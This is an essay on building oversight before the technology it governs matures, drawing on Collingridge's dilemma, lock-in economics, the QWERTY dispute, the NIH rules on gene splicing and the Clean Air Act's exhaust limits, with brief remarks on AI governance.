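# Building AI oversight before the capabilities it is meant to govern

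## Why it might matter when oversight is built

AI oversight means inspecting, restricting and correcting artificial intelligence systems. It needs software that monitors what a model does, standards for testing it, checks on the chips that run it, ways to identify programs that act on someone's behalf, and legal tests that determine which systems carry which duties. Some people argue that governments and companies should build these tools and rules before AI develops the capabilities they are meant to govern. They reason that a young technology still has several possible designs and that early controls can influence which one is adopted, while later controls have to work around a design that everyone already uses. Others worry that nobody knows enough at the start to write a good control, and that a bad one may entrench a poor design.

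Both positions are older than AI, and both depend on a few distinctions. *Oversight infrastructure* means the technical tools, standards, institutions and legal tests through which people inspect, restrict or correct a technology. It includes an airliner's flight recorder and the agency that reads it after a crash. An *early control* is in force before the technology is in mass use, as when countries banned human cloning before anyone had cloned a person. A *late control* comes after mass adoption and usually modifies what people have already installed, like a law that requires smoke alarms in existing houses. *Architecture* is the basic design of a system, such as whether a car runs on steam, petrol or a battery.

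Rules also differ in how much of the design they settle. A *performance standard* sets a result and leaves the design open (a door must hold back fire for thirty minutes). A *design standard* prescribes or assumes a particular design (the door must be steel of a certain thickness). Someone writing a design standard early has to guess which design to prescribe. Writing a performance standard early takes less guesswork, but still some, because somebody has to measure the result, and a test rig built for hinged doors may be useless for a roller shutter.

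### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a scholar of technology and society, gave the timing problem its standard form in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. To avoid a technology's harms, people must know about them and be able to change the technology. Early on, they can change it easily but cannot foresee the harms. By the time they can see the harms, "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

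*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908, designers could have changed almost anything about it, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the problems with leaded petrol. Those harms are now well known, but the car has become so tied to other technologies that changing it means changing them too.

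Collingridge preferred to address this problem by making decisions that are easy to reverse, and did not think better forecasting would solve it. He called a decision corrigible if people can discover a mistake in it quickly and correct it at little expense. From case studies that included nuclear power, high-rise housing and the space shuttle, he identified some signs that a decision will be hard to correct, including long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure.

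Croy points out a problem with this advice, which is that corrigibility costs money and somebody has to decide how much to spend on it. Nobody in 1908 could have priced a programme to monitor air pollution from cars, because nobody knew there would be any. If prediction is impossible, developers can't tell whether future mistakes will be serious enough to justify the expense. Croy answers that foresight comes in degrees. The consequences of an electric car were far easier to forecast in 1990 than those of the petrol car had been in 1908. While little is known, Croy argues, developers should pursue several designs and make sure that at least some of them are easy to correct.

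That seems right, and it makes the dilemma less absolute than it is usually presented. An early control needs some forecast, but a rough one may be enough. The dilemma also applies to the controls themselves. A licensing code or monitoring system has sunk costs, trained staff and other systems that depend on it, and people who design it early do so when they know least.

### How a small early push can decide a market

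Collingridge called the late condition entrenchment. Genus and Stirling connect it with what economists call lock-in, where a design or rule persists because switching is costly, even if a better one exists. The economist W. Brian Arthur modeled how a market can become locked in. He set out an early version of the model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). The famous version appeared in 1989 and has more than 13,000 citations, according to Page in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*.

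Two designs, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Buyers arrive one at a time, each when their old machine wears out, and each buys once and keeps the purchase. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B. An outside observer knows everything about the buyers except the order in which they will arrive, so to the observer each new buyer is equally likely to prefer A or B.

The model's outcome depends on increasing returns, the tendency of a design to become more attractive as more people adopt it. Makers learn to improve a design as they sell it, and users benefit from having what others have. At first each buyer chooses the design they naturally prefer, and the lead of one design over the other rises and falls by one sale at a time. Eventually the lead grows so large that even buyers who would naturally prefer the lagging design choose the leader. Each sale then widens the gap,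 and the lagging design never catches up. Arthur shows that this happens with probability one, and that nobody can predict which design will win. With constant or diminishing returns, the market instead settles near an even split, whatever the order of the early buyers.

An example with invented numbers illustrates what this implies for a regulator. Suppose each buyer values the design they prefer 10 units more than the other, and each past sale of a design adds 1 unit to its value. Suppose also that a buyer who values the two equally chooses the one with more sales. Once a design leads by 10 sales, even buyers who prefer the other will choose it, and the market is locked in. Sales start level, midway between the two lock-in points, so each design has a 50% chance of winning.

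Suppose a rule attaches a compliance cost of 8 to design B from the first sale, perhaps because inspectors find B harder to examine. B's supporters now prefer it by 2 and A's supporters prefer A by 18, so A needs a lead of 2 to lock the market in, while B needs a lead of 18. In a fair coin-toss walk, the average position stays at zero. If *p* is A's chance of winning, then 2*p* − 18(1 − *p*) = 0, which gives *p* = 0.9. The cost is smaller than any single buyer's original preference, but it raises A's chance from 50% to 90% and shortens the contest from an average of 100 sales to 36.

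The same cost does less the later it comes:

| B's lead when the cost of 8 begins | A's chance without the cost | A's chance with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 90% |
| 5 | 25% | 65% |
| 9 | 5% | 45% |
| 14 | 0% | 20% |
| 18 or more | 0% | 0% |

Once B leads by 30, the cost must exceed 20 before A's supporters return to A, and it must exceed 40 before B's supporters switch too. Between 20 and 40, the rule gives A a chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. At a cost of 25, for example, that chance is one in four. Arthur noted the same problem with subsidies for road and rail. A small subsidy to the mode that has fallen behind achieves nothing, and a large one can drive out the leader.

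Only the lead matters in this calculation, so a control can come decades after an invention and still be early if few people have adopted it. The calculation also doesn't assume that A is the better design. If the regulator had mistakenly put the cost on the design that would have served everyone best, that design would have lost with the same 90% probability.

### The typewriter dispute

Economists have debated whether real markets behave like this mostly using the example of the typewriter. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) describes how Christopher Latham Sholes rearranged the keys of an early machine by trial and error to stop its typebars from jamming. Remington began manufacturing it in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rival machines were appearing that had no typebars to jam. Some had an "Ideal" keyboard,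 whose home row held ten letters that could spell over 70% of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was converging on QWERTY.

David's explanation is touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and used the Remington layout from the start. A typist's training was useful only on a machine with the same layout. QWERTY training became more valuable as more QWERTY machines came into use, and the machines became more valuable as more typists learned the layout. Retraining typists was expensive, but manufacturers could by then rearrange their keys cheaply, so they adopted the layout typists already knew. David calls these three conditions technical interrelatedness, economies of scale and quasi-irreversibility of investment.

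Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the story in 1990, chiefly the claim that QWERTY is worse than its rivals. David had cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on the rival Dvorak keyboard paid for itself within ten days. According to *Path Dependence*, Puffert's survey of the controversy, Liebowitz and Margolis showed that such claims rested on dubious experiments. The ergonomic studies they cited gave Dvorak an advantage of 2 to 6% at most, too little to cover the cost of retraining. (Puffert also reports an estimate of about 10% from the ergonomics expert Donald Norman.) QWERTY may even have been well engineered. *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011) finds it about as close to optimal as its designers could have managed in 1873 for a problem that was serious but temporary, though the layout stayed in use after the problem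 had gone.

Liebowitz and Margolis broadened their criticism in *Path Dependence, Lock-in and History* (1995), which distinguishes three cases in which an old choice persists. In the first, it does no harm. In the second, people regret it, but nobody could have known better or switching would cost more than it gains. In the third, people could have had the better outcome at an acceptable cost and still failed to get it. They counted only the third as market failure, and held that nobody had demonstrated a case of it. Part of their argument uses a variant of Arthur's model in which design A is worth 10 to the first buyer and B only 4, but B improves faster and overtakes A after 30 adoptions. In Arthur's version, everyone buys A forever. Liebowitz and Margolis objected that a supplier who owned B and foresaw its improvement would sell it at a loss to the first buyers and recover the money later.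 Consistent with their view, a 2009 laboratory experiment by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan found no instance of a market staying with an inferior product, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021).

Puffert replies that people usually lack the foresight this argument requires when a technology is new. David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, objects to the burden of proof that sceptics impose. They had asked why a firm with thousands of typists doesn't adopt a better keyboard if one exists. David calls this test circular because it presumes that markets correct their failures, and he asks why the sceptics don't have to show that the losses are small.

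The critics have the stronger case on keyboards, but their argument settles less about oversight. Liebowitz and Margolis see no market failure when a society keeps a flawed design because switching now would cost more than it would gain. That is exactly the late stage Collingridge describes, which advocates of early control want to avoid. In *Path Dependence*, Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) also limit their negative finding to private markets and say that less is known outside them. Legal tests and government standards lie largely outside private markets, and public choices have shaped private markets too. According to Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, the US Navy's choice for submarines gave one reactor design its lead in civilian power.

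Puffert's strongest example of costly persistence is the small, antiquated wagons in which British railways hauled coal well into the twentieth century. Many of the wagons belonged to the collieries. In the mid-nineteenth century this arrangement suited both sides, and regulation protected the wagon owners from unfair dealing by the railways. By the early twentieth century, the same regulation forced the railways either to carry the old wagons at set rates or to pay heavy compensation. The historian Scott, whose research Puffert reports, calculates that modern wagons would have cut railway operating costs by about 56%. Another historian, Van Vleck, had defended the small wagons as a way of delivering small loads, but Scott found that few coal users benefited. The wagons disappeared only after the state nationalised both industries following the Second World War. It is unclear whether even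 this example meets the critics' strictest test, because Scott did not estimate what it would have cost to change the rules earlier. But it does show that a regulation that was sensible at first later helped keep an obsolete design in use.

### Path dependence in writing about AI

Recent writing on AI takes up both lines of thought. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* applies Collingridge directly and observes that most states concentrate on predicting and averting harms, whereas Collingridge saw more promise in keeping decisions flexible or reversible. It adds that his approach risks acting too late. Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, proposes that developers and policymakers working on emerging technologies in general should be in contact early and often, so that both can test and revise as they learn. This proposal is close to Croy's recommendation, but it does not specify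 who pays when a revision is expensive.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) is closer to Arthur. It criticises scenarios in which people gradually lose control to AI, because in them every feedback makes matters worse and nobody pushes back. It lists path dependence and lock-in among the social mechanisms likely to become significant before or during the deployment of advanced AI. Jedlička expects such mechanisms to make AI's course branch or reverse, and offers the historical analogies mainly as heuristics. They suggest that more than one path is open, but the strength of any particular lock-in still has to be measured.

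That strength probably varies a lot within AI. David's three conditions seem to hold for hardware: chips, software and engineers' skills have to fit one another, a widely used design attracts more of all three, and a chip factory is hard to repurpose. Models should be easier to redirect than a railway, because companies replace them within months. But a new model can keep the old architecture, run on the same chips and connect to other software through the same standards. The architecture may matter most to an overseer. Anyone who monitors a model by reading the text it writes while working, for example, has an interest in whether developers move to looped transformers, which pass their internal state through the same layers several times before writing the next token.

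### Four questions for each case

The argument for early oversight therefore needs to be tested against particular controls. Nine cases, five from older technologies and four from AI, can be compared on the same four questions.

1. When did the control arrive? The relevant clock is adoption. A rule written thirty years after an invention may precede its mass use, and a rule written after two years may come too late.

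2. What design did the control assume? A design standard states its assumption openly. With a performance standard one has to look at how inspectors measure the result, and at which designs that method cannot handle.

3. Did the control change which design won? This is the hardest to establish, because a control can precede a winner without having picked it. David's 1999 essay suggests what to look for: a moment when more than one path was feasible, and a choice that later events would not soon have undone anyway.

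4. What did it cost to revise the control? The bill includes time and legal change as well as money, and it may fall on people who had no part in the original decision, as it did on the railways that were still paying for rules meant to protect the wagon owners of the 1850s.

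## Gene splicing: safety rules before an industry existed

Gene splicing, or recombinant DNA, joins a piece of DNA from one organism to DNA that can multiply inside another, usually a bacterium. Every time the bacterium divides, it copies the added DNA. Scientists first reported the technique in 1972. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's biomedical research, issued safety rules for it in 1976, before anyone had sold a product made this way.

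### From a pause to a rulebook

Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, traces the alarm over gene splicing to the summer of 1971. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a course about a plan to put genes from SV40, a virus that causes tumours in laboratory animals, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The course's instructor urged Berg to stop the work, and Mertz dropped it. Two years later John Morrow, another of Berg's students, cloned frog DNA in *E. coli* with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer. Bacteria that could carry animal genes might manufacture insulin, but they might also spread a cancer gene.

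Scientists at a 1973 conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risk, and it set up a committee under Berg. In July 1974 the committee published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria resistance to drugs they did not already resist. The other joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small loops of bacterial DNA used to carry genes into cells. The letter also asked NIH to write guidelines and called for an international conference.

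About 150 people from 15 countries met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. They recommended going ahead with most experiments, under precautions matched to the estimated risk. NIH's new advisory committee met the day after the conference closed and adopted draft guidelines that December, according to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983). After a public hearing and further changes, NIH announced final rules in June 1976 that were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. Boyer and a young venture capitalist, Robert Swanson, had founded Genentech two months earlier.

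### How the rules worked

NIH ruled out some experiments, such as splicing in the gene for botulinum toxin or releasing altered organisms into the environment. For the rest, it combined two kinds of barrier, which *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) describes in detail.

Physical containment had four levels. P1 required the ordinary good practice of a hospital microbiology laboratory. P2 added safety cabinets for certain operations. In a P3 laboratory, air flowed inward to keep microbes in. At P4, scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets, inside an isolated facility.

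Biological containment depended on using an organism that would survive poorly if it escaped. All three levels used *E. coli* K-12, a harmless laboratory strain. EK1 meant ordinary K-12 with plasmids or viruses that seldom spread to other bacteria. EK2 required a weakened version and laboratory tests showing that the added DNA would almost never survive outside the lab. For EK3, scientists also had to confirm those results in animals, including humans or other primates.

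Each experiment needed one level of each kind. The table shows some of the pairings for "shotgun" experiments, in which a scientist splices in unsorted fragments of an organism's whole DNA.

| Source of the DNA | Containment required in 1976 |
|---|---|
| Bacteria of the lowest hazard class that already exchange genes with *E. coli* | P1 and EK1 |
| Harmless plants | P2 and EK1 |
| Birds | P3 and EK2 |
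| Primates | P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3 |

The rules were loosest for DNA from bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli*, because those combinations had probably occurred in nature before. Primate DNA had the strictest rules because it might carry viruses that infect people, or genes that would act in a human body. A scientist who first purified a fragment to 99% and showed that it carried no harmful genes could drop one level on either scale. For bird DNA, that meant P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1.

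The committee admitted that it was guessing at the hazards, so it set the levels high at first, planned to lower them only on good evidence, and promised a review at least once a year. It was wrong to expect that EK3 organisms would be developed. By January 1977 nobody had submitted one for certification, and in 1981 the Office of Technology Assessment's *Regulation of Genetic Engineering*, written for Congress, reported that nothing yet qualified for the equivalent level. Without them, shotgun work on primate DNA was possible in the first years only in the country's few P4 laboratories.

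### Did the rules choose the bacterium?

The rules as a whole were based on a particular design, since EK2 applied only to K-12 and anyone who wanted to use a different host had to persuade NIH to certify it. Within K-12, EK2 resembled a performance standard, because it set a maximum survival rate and let scientists decide how to weaken the bacterium.

This put rivals at some disadvantage. The National Science Foundation once relied on an ambiguous sentence in the 1976 text to fund work in a species of yeast that NIH had not certified. NIH then rewrote the text to make clear that only its director could certify such hosts. The Office of Technology Assessment also reports that some European companies gained an advantage by cloning in certain bacteria under conditions the American rules prohibited.

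However, K-12 was far ahead before any of this. Charles Clifton had studied it early in the twentieth century, and Edward Tatum and Joshua Lederberg's Nobel-winning work later made *E. coli* a standard research organism, as *Sequencing a piece of history* recounts. Morrow, Cohen and Boyer had already used *E. coli* for their cloning. NIH's committee was not enthusiastic about the choice, because it worried that other strains of *E. coli* live in people. It urged scientists to develop alternatives, but those still lacked usable plasmids or viruses to carry genes into them. So in 1976 there was hardly a second feasible path, which David's test requires.

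By 1981 scientists were using K-12 in about 80% of the experiments the rules covered. *E. coli Hosts* reports that almost all the strains now used in recombinant DNA work descend from it, and attributes this to how easy *E. coli* is to manipulate genetically. The rules probably protected K-12's lead for a few years but didn't create it.

Chi1776 is a better test of what certification could do, because Roy Curtiss and colleagues built it for safety. It was a K-12 strain that could not grow unless the laboratory supplied two substances, diaminopimelic acid and thymine (or the related thymidine). *Auxotrophy to Xeno-DNA* calls it the first *E. coli* strain built to be dependent in this way for biosafety. According to Curtiss's patent, *Modified microorganisms and method of preparing and using same*, some of the strain's mutations also made the cells fragile, so scientists could break them open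 more easily to recover the DNA.

NIH had certified chi1776 by January 1977. For the next few years, anyone who wanted to put bird or mammal DNA into K-12 had to use it or another certified system. Then NIH relaxed the requirements, and by July 1981 most K-12 work no longer needed a weakened strain. Some laboratories may have chosen to keep using chi1776, but the requirement that created demand for it lasted less than five years. Certification had made a safer strain available, but scientists still preferred ordinary K-12, which remained the standard.

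### Loosening the rules

The first revision was slow. In June 1977 experts met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. NIH's committee had already begun a redraft, which NIH published that September. Two public hearings and a second draft followed, and NIH mailed that draft to more than 2,500 people. The new rules, issued in December 1978, generally lowered containment levels and exempted the experiments that seemed least hazardous.

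The revised rules also included a procedure for further changes. Anyone could propose an amendment. NIH published it at least 30 days before a meeting of the advisory committee, which debated it in public and voted. The NIH director then decided. At the same time, the committee grew to 25 members, at least six of whom had to know about such fields as law, public attitudes or the environment. Talbot counts a change roughly every three months from then until August 1982, which was far more often than rules for nuclear reactors changed.

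Johnson's briefing for Congress, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (1982), lists the main steps. In January 1980 NIH lowered the physical containment for many K-12 experiments and let most of the scientists concerned notify only a local safety committee. It made further cuts that November. By then scientists could do about 85% of permitted experiments at the lowest levels of containment, and about 97% no longer needed federal registration or review, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. The rules still covered those experiments, but in July 1981, after a letter from representatives of the local committees, NIH exempted research with K-12 and a few other hosts altogether. If K-12 still accounted for about 80% of the field's work, the exemption removed roughly that share from the rules five years after they began. The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026)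 still lists cloning in K-12, in yeast and in the bacterium *B. subtilis* as exempt, except with DNA from dangerous pathogens.

In April 1981 David Baltimore, who had helped write the 1974 letter, and Allan Campbell proposed going further by turning the rules into a voluntary code with no penalties. The committee eventually voted 17 to 3 for a version by Susan Gottesman that simplified the rules but kept them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. NIH adopted it in April 1982.

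NIH published its plan for a programme of risk experiments only in 1979, so the first big relaxation of the rules rested more on expert consensus than on that programme's results. Later experience supported the experts. By 1983, Talbot writes, thousands of laboratories had produced millions of altered clones, and nobody had demonstrated any harm. That record alone can't show that the original precautions were unnecessary, since they might have prevented harm, but by then laboratories had also worked under much looser rules for several years without any demonstrated harm.

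The revisions were easy to adopt. A laboratory that had built a P3 facility could stop using it for work that now needed only P1. Tightening the rules would have been harder, because laboratories would have had to rebuild their facilities or halt their experiments. NIH had started with strict rules, so later corrections were likely to loosen them. The rules were also easier to revise because they were conditions attached to grants. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 alone, but none reached the floor of either house. If one had passed, Congress might have had to amend a statute whenever the science changed.

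The strict initial rules delayed some American work. Two European groups got about a year's head start on cloning the hepatitis B virus while the American rules prohibited it, and some drug companies lost time building better containment. The Office of Technology Assessment, which reports both examples, says there is little information on such losses. It also says that because companies knew about the safety concerns before they invested heavily, they would not have to add expensive controls later.

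### Laboratories and firms outside the rules

NIH could enforce its rules only by withholding money. Other federal agencies adopted them for their own grantees, but a private company with no federal funding could legally ignore the rules. In 1980 NIH added a voluntary compliance scheme, and 51 companies had registered their safety committees by the time Talbot wrote.

NIH's own advisers doubted that voluntary compliance was enough. In May 1979 they voted nine to six, with six abstentions, in favour of making compliance mandatory for institutions without NIH funding, but Joseph Califano, the cabinet secretary responsible, kept it voluntary. From September 1979 the advisory committee reviewed companies' plans for large-scale production, but it had no expert in industrial fermentation until January 1981 and could not punish companies that broke the rules. One member, the lawyer Patricia King,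 called voluntary compliance "the worst of all possible worlds" because the committee seemed to endorse projects it had no authority over.

The Office of Technology Assessment suggests why companies might comply anyway. A court would probably use the NIH rules to judge whether a firm had been negligent, and open defiance might have revived the bills in Congress. Drug makers already took similar precautions to keep their products free of contamination. These incentives were weaker for newcomers who had not lived through the earlier controversy.

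Labs that received funding didn't always follow the rules either. In early 1977 Axel Ullrich, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, was racing to clone the rat insulin gene and used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified, apparently by mistake. Yi reports that the group discovered the breach on 4 February and kept working with the clones before destroying them. The group then published an experiment that used a certified plasmid. It had finished this experiment only three weeks after the plasmid was certified, and some people suspected that the work had not happened as described.

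By 1981 NIH knew of three violations, none of which had endangered anyone. The Office of Technology Assessment declined to conclude that compliance was good, because other violations might have gone unreported. NIH had also just abolished the document it used to monitor the riskier experiments.

### What the scientists left off the agenda

Critics complain that Asilomar treated gene splicing only as a problem of laboratory safety. Yi revived this criticism in February 2025, fifty years after the conference. Baltimore opened the meeting by excluding human genetic engineering and military uses from discussion. The organisers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who wanted to discuss eugenics and who should control research, but did not invite him. Commercial interests also received little attention. Few of the scientists at Asilomar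 knew that Stanford had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique in November 1974, four months after both men signed the letter calling for a pause. Cohen later argued that the patent would improve safety because Stanford would require licensees to follow the NIH rules. Yi finds little evidence that it did, and cites the insulin race as a counterexample.

The Office of Technology Assessment partly defends the focus on safety. Scientists were already doing the experiments, so the immediate danger was to health and the environment, and it was arguably too soon to settle the wider ethical questions. The public could comment at hearings in 1976, 1977 and 1978. Congress could have reconsidered the whole matter in 1977, but its main bills were written on the assumption that the research would continue.

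Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* instead treats the scientists' self-regulation as a small part of a larger public process. On the evening NIH announced its rules, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on whether Harvard and MIT should do the research at all. The city then appointed a review board whose members included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business. None of them knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After hearing more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended the NIH rules with some additions, including regular inspections. The council adopted an ordinance in February 1977. Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry. Harvard and MIT might have drawn the industry there whatever the rules, but the stricter rules evidently didn't drive it out.

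Cambridge is good evidence against the charge that scientists alone decided what was safe, but a weaker answer to concerns about ownership and profit. Limiting the rules to laboratory safety made them easier to correct, because scientists could test whether K-12 survives in the gut but could not determine by experiment who ought to own the technique. Decisions about ownership went ahead anyway, and in June 1980 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that inventors could patent living things made by genetic engineering. A year later the Office of Technology Assessment warned that if the public joined such debates only when it chose to, strong vested interests would sometimes already be in place.

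## Car exhaust: a limit set before anyone could meet it

On 31 December 1970 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require cuts of about 90% in three pollutants from car exhaust within six years, and left carmakers to work out how. The limit came half a century after Americans began driving cars in large numbers, but before any mass-produced car carried the equipment that would clean the exhaust.

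### Why Congress set the limit first

Carmakers already thought the most promising device was the catalytic converter, a canister in the exhaust pipe where a catalyst helps turn pollutants into harmless gases. Their joint research group reported on it in 1957 but warned readers not to expect it on cars soon.

In 1963 California tried to speed up the adoption of exhaust controls with a law that would make them compulsory once the state had certified practical ones. *Case Study of the Innovation Process* (Dexter, 1979) describes what happened next. In March 1964 the carmakers said they could not install any controls before the 1967 models. In June the state certified four devices, three of them converters from outside firms. In August the carmakers announced that their 1966 models could comply after all, using their own equipment. They adjusted the carburettor and the spark timing instead of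 using the converters, and most added an air pump.

Customers weren't asking for converters either. In 1970 Phil Myers, president of the Society for Automotive Engineers, wrote that individual buyers would not choose to pay more for a cleaner car, so government had to shape the market (Ann Johnson, *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile*).

The 1970 amendments therefore set a performance standard. The new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) expressed the limits in grams per mile, and cars had to stay within them for 50,000 miles.

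| Pollutant | Uncontrolled car | Limit for 1974 models | Limit under the 1970 law | Original model year | Model year it took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) | 8.7 | 3.0 | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 87 | 28 | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 3.5 | 3.1 | 0.4 | 1976 | 1994 |

Congress meant these limits to "force the state of the art", a phrase that Judge Leventhal (1973) quotes in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*. Economists call such rules technology-forcing. The law's only exception let the EPA suspend the limits for a single year if the carmakers had tried in good faith, the technology was unavailable, a National Academy of Sciences study hadn't found otherwise, and a delay was essential to the public interest.

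### The converter and Honda's engine

The three pollutants are hard to control together. Hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide come from fuel that hasn't burned completely, so hotter and more thorough burning reduces them. But higher temperatures also cause more nitrogen and oxygen to combine into nitrogen oxides.

The first converters dealt only with hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide. The exhaust flowed over ceramic coated with platinum or similar metals, where the two pollutants reacted with oxygen to form carbon dioxide and water. The EPA estimated that even a mediocre converter would destroy 80% of the carbon monoxide and about half the hydrocarbons.

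Honda changed the combustion instead. *Honda Motor Company's CVCC Engine* (Abernathy and Ronan, 1980) explains how the engine worked. Each cylinder had a small extra chamber around the spark plug, with its own valve. The carburettor fed this chamber a rich mixture of about four parts air to one part fuel, which made up 5% of the charge. The other 95% went into the main cylinder at about 20 to 1, which is too lean to ignite reliably from a spark. The spark lit the rich mixture, and its flame lit the lean one. The main charge then burned slowly, at a peak temperature low enough to limit nitrogen oxides, while the cylinder stayed warm long enough to burn most of the other two pollutants.

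In late 1972 the EPA tested Honda's prototypes. After high mileage and without a converter, the engine emitted 0.26 grams of hydrocarbons and 2.57 grams of carbon monoxide per mile, well inside the 1975 limits. Honda then dropped its request for a delay, according to Time's *Honda Comes Clean*.

American engineers objected that the design would not work in big cars and would waste fuel. Honda answered the first objection by fitting its cylinder heads to two General Motors cars, a Vega and a much heavier V8 Impala. Both met the 1975 limits. The EPA at first found that a car with the engine used about 20% more fuel than other cars of its weight, though it was also more powerful. From 1974 to 1977 the agency rated Honda's Civic the most fuel-efficient car it tested.

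### How the deadline favoured the converter

In the spring of 1972, five carmakers asked for the one-year suspension. EPA administrator William Ruckelshaus refused in May. The agency had data from 500 test vehicles. Only one had met both limits, and none had run the full 50,000 miles. Ruckelshaus relied on a projection of how the technology would improve.

In February 1973 the appeals court told the EPA to reconsider. Leventhal reasoned that wrongly refusing to suspend the limits risked more harm than suspending them unnecessarily. A suspension would add a modest amount of pollution for a year, whereas a refusal could disrupt an industry on which about one American job in seven depended.

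Ruckelshaus granted the suspension in April (Senate Committee on Public Works, *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension*, 1973). He found that diesel engines, rotary engines and engines like Honda's could all meet the 1975 limits. But the industry expected to sell at least ten million cars that year and could switch only a fraction of them to a new engine in time. Carmakers could instead fit a converter to the exhaust pipe of an engine they were already making.

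So the deadline did much to determine which technology carmakers chose. Leventhal had noticed that although Congress expected the law to make carmakers study new kinds of engine, most of their work had narrowed to converters, and even another year might be too short for a different approach. GM's president said in May 1973 that the company had asked Honda about supplying 400,000 engines for its 1975 cars, and Honda replied that it had neither the "interest nor capacity". Ford bought a licence but estimated that converting a single engine line would cost $150 million. By then GM had invested about $215 million in converters, according to one estimate that Dexter cites.

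The test procedure also made the limit easier to meet. Converters wear out, so the EPA allowed carmakers to replace the converter once during the 50,000-mile test. A later version of the device depended on an oxygen sensor that lasted only 15,000 miles. Dexter infers that the agency decided the sensor was not major equipment, which would have had to last the full 50,000 miles.

The largest accommodation was a change to fuel. Most petrol contained lead, which ruins a catalyst by coating it. When the catalyst maker Engelhard announced in 1972 that its converter had met the limits for 50,000 miles, Ford replied that Engelhard had used lead-free fuel that drivers would not be able to buy in 1975. The EPA removed that objection by changing the fuel supply. Its rules required new cars with converters to use unleaded petrol, and lead began to be phased out of all petrol in 1974, according to *Policy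 Evolution Under the Clean Air Act*. Honda's engine ran on leaded or unleaded petrol, which was an advantage while some filling stations still sold only leaded, as Japanese Nostalgic Car's *How Honda's CVCC beat its rivals* points out.

Each of these decisions had a good reason, and taking lead out of petrol was a public health gain in its own right. But Honda's engine needed none of them. Although the law didn't require any particular technology, the agency spent several years making one workable.

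### The interim limits

For 1975 Ruckelshaus set temporary limits of 1.5 grams of hydrocarbons and 15 grams of carbon monoxide, about half the 1974 levels. Most models could meet these without a converter. In California, which had about 10% of the market, he set the limits at 0.9 and 9 grams so that every car would need a converter. Nobody had mass-produced converters before, and a parts shortage in one state would do less damage than a national shortage.

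Carmakers went further than the national limits required. GM put converters on all its 1975 cars, Chrysler on 75% and Ford on 70%. GM did so partly to improve fuel economy. Its 1974 cars had the worst mileage of any American maker's, and once a converter was cleaning up the exhaust, engineers could retune the engine for efficiency. This makes it harder to credit the converter's adoption to the deadline alone, since for GM it was also the better product.

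Cost doesn't seem to have decided the contest. Converters added about $110 to the price of a 1975 car. Honda expected its engine to add between $100 and $200 to the price of a Civic.

### Nitrogen oxides and the three-way catalyst

The limit on nitrogen oxides did more lasting damage to the converter's rivals. Honda's engine had emitted 0.98 grams per mile in the EPA's high-mileage test, more than twice the 0.4 that Congress wanted by 1976. Chrysler was developing a "lean-burn" engine that ran on 18 parts air to one part fuel and used electronics to time each spark. Like Honda's, it did well on the first two pollutants but had trouble with nitrogen oxides. Chrysler urged Congress to freeze the nitrogen oxide limit at 3.1 grams, arguing that this would open the way for lean-burn. Chrysler didn't get the freeze, and it cut its plans for the 1976 model year from 200,000 lean-burn cars to 65,000.

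Adding the metal rhodium to a converter lets it break down nitrogen oxides as well. This three-way catalyst works properly only when the engine burns about 14.5 parts air to one part fuel. It stops removing nitrogen oxides if there is more air than that, and the other two pollutants if there is less. An oxygen sensor in the exhaust therefore sends its readings to a small computer, which keeps correcting the mixture.

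A GM vice president called the idea "a theoretical possibility" in early 1975. In June 1976 California announced test results for four Volvos that used it. Adjusted for wear over 50,000 miles, their emissions averaged 0.20 grams of hydrocarbons, 2.8 of carbon monoxide and 0.17 of nitrogen oxides per mile. The cars met all three of the 1970 limits and used less fuel than the Volvos on sale in other states.

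Congress was then considering whether to postpone the limits until 1985. Dexter thinks the Volvo results were probably a major reason it didn't. In 1977 Congress set the nitrogen oxide limit at 1.0 gram from 1981. Based on the 1972 figures, a Honda Civic would have narrowly passed, but the converted GM Vega, at 1.18 grams, would have failed. Carmakers couldn't fix this by adding a three-way catalyst to a lean engine, because the engine's exhaust contained too much oxygen. GM decided to put the new catalyst on all its American cars from 1981.

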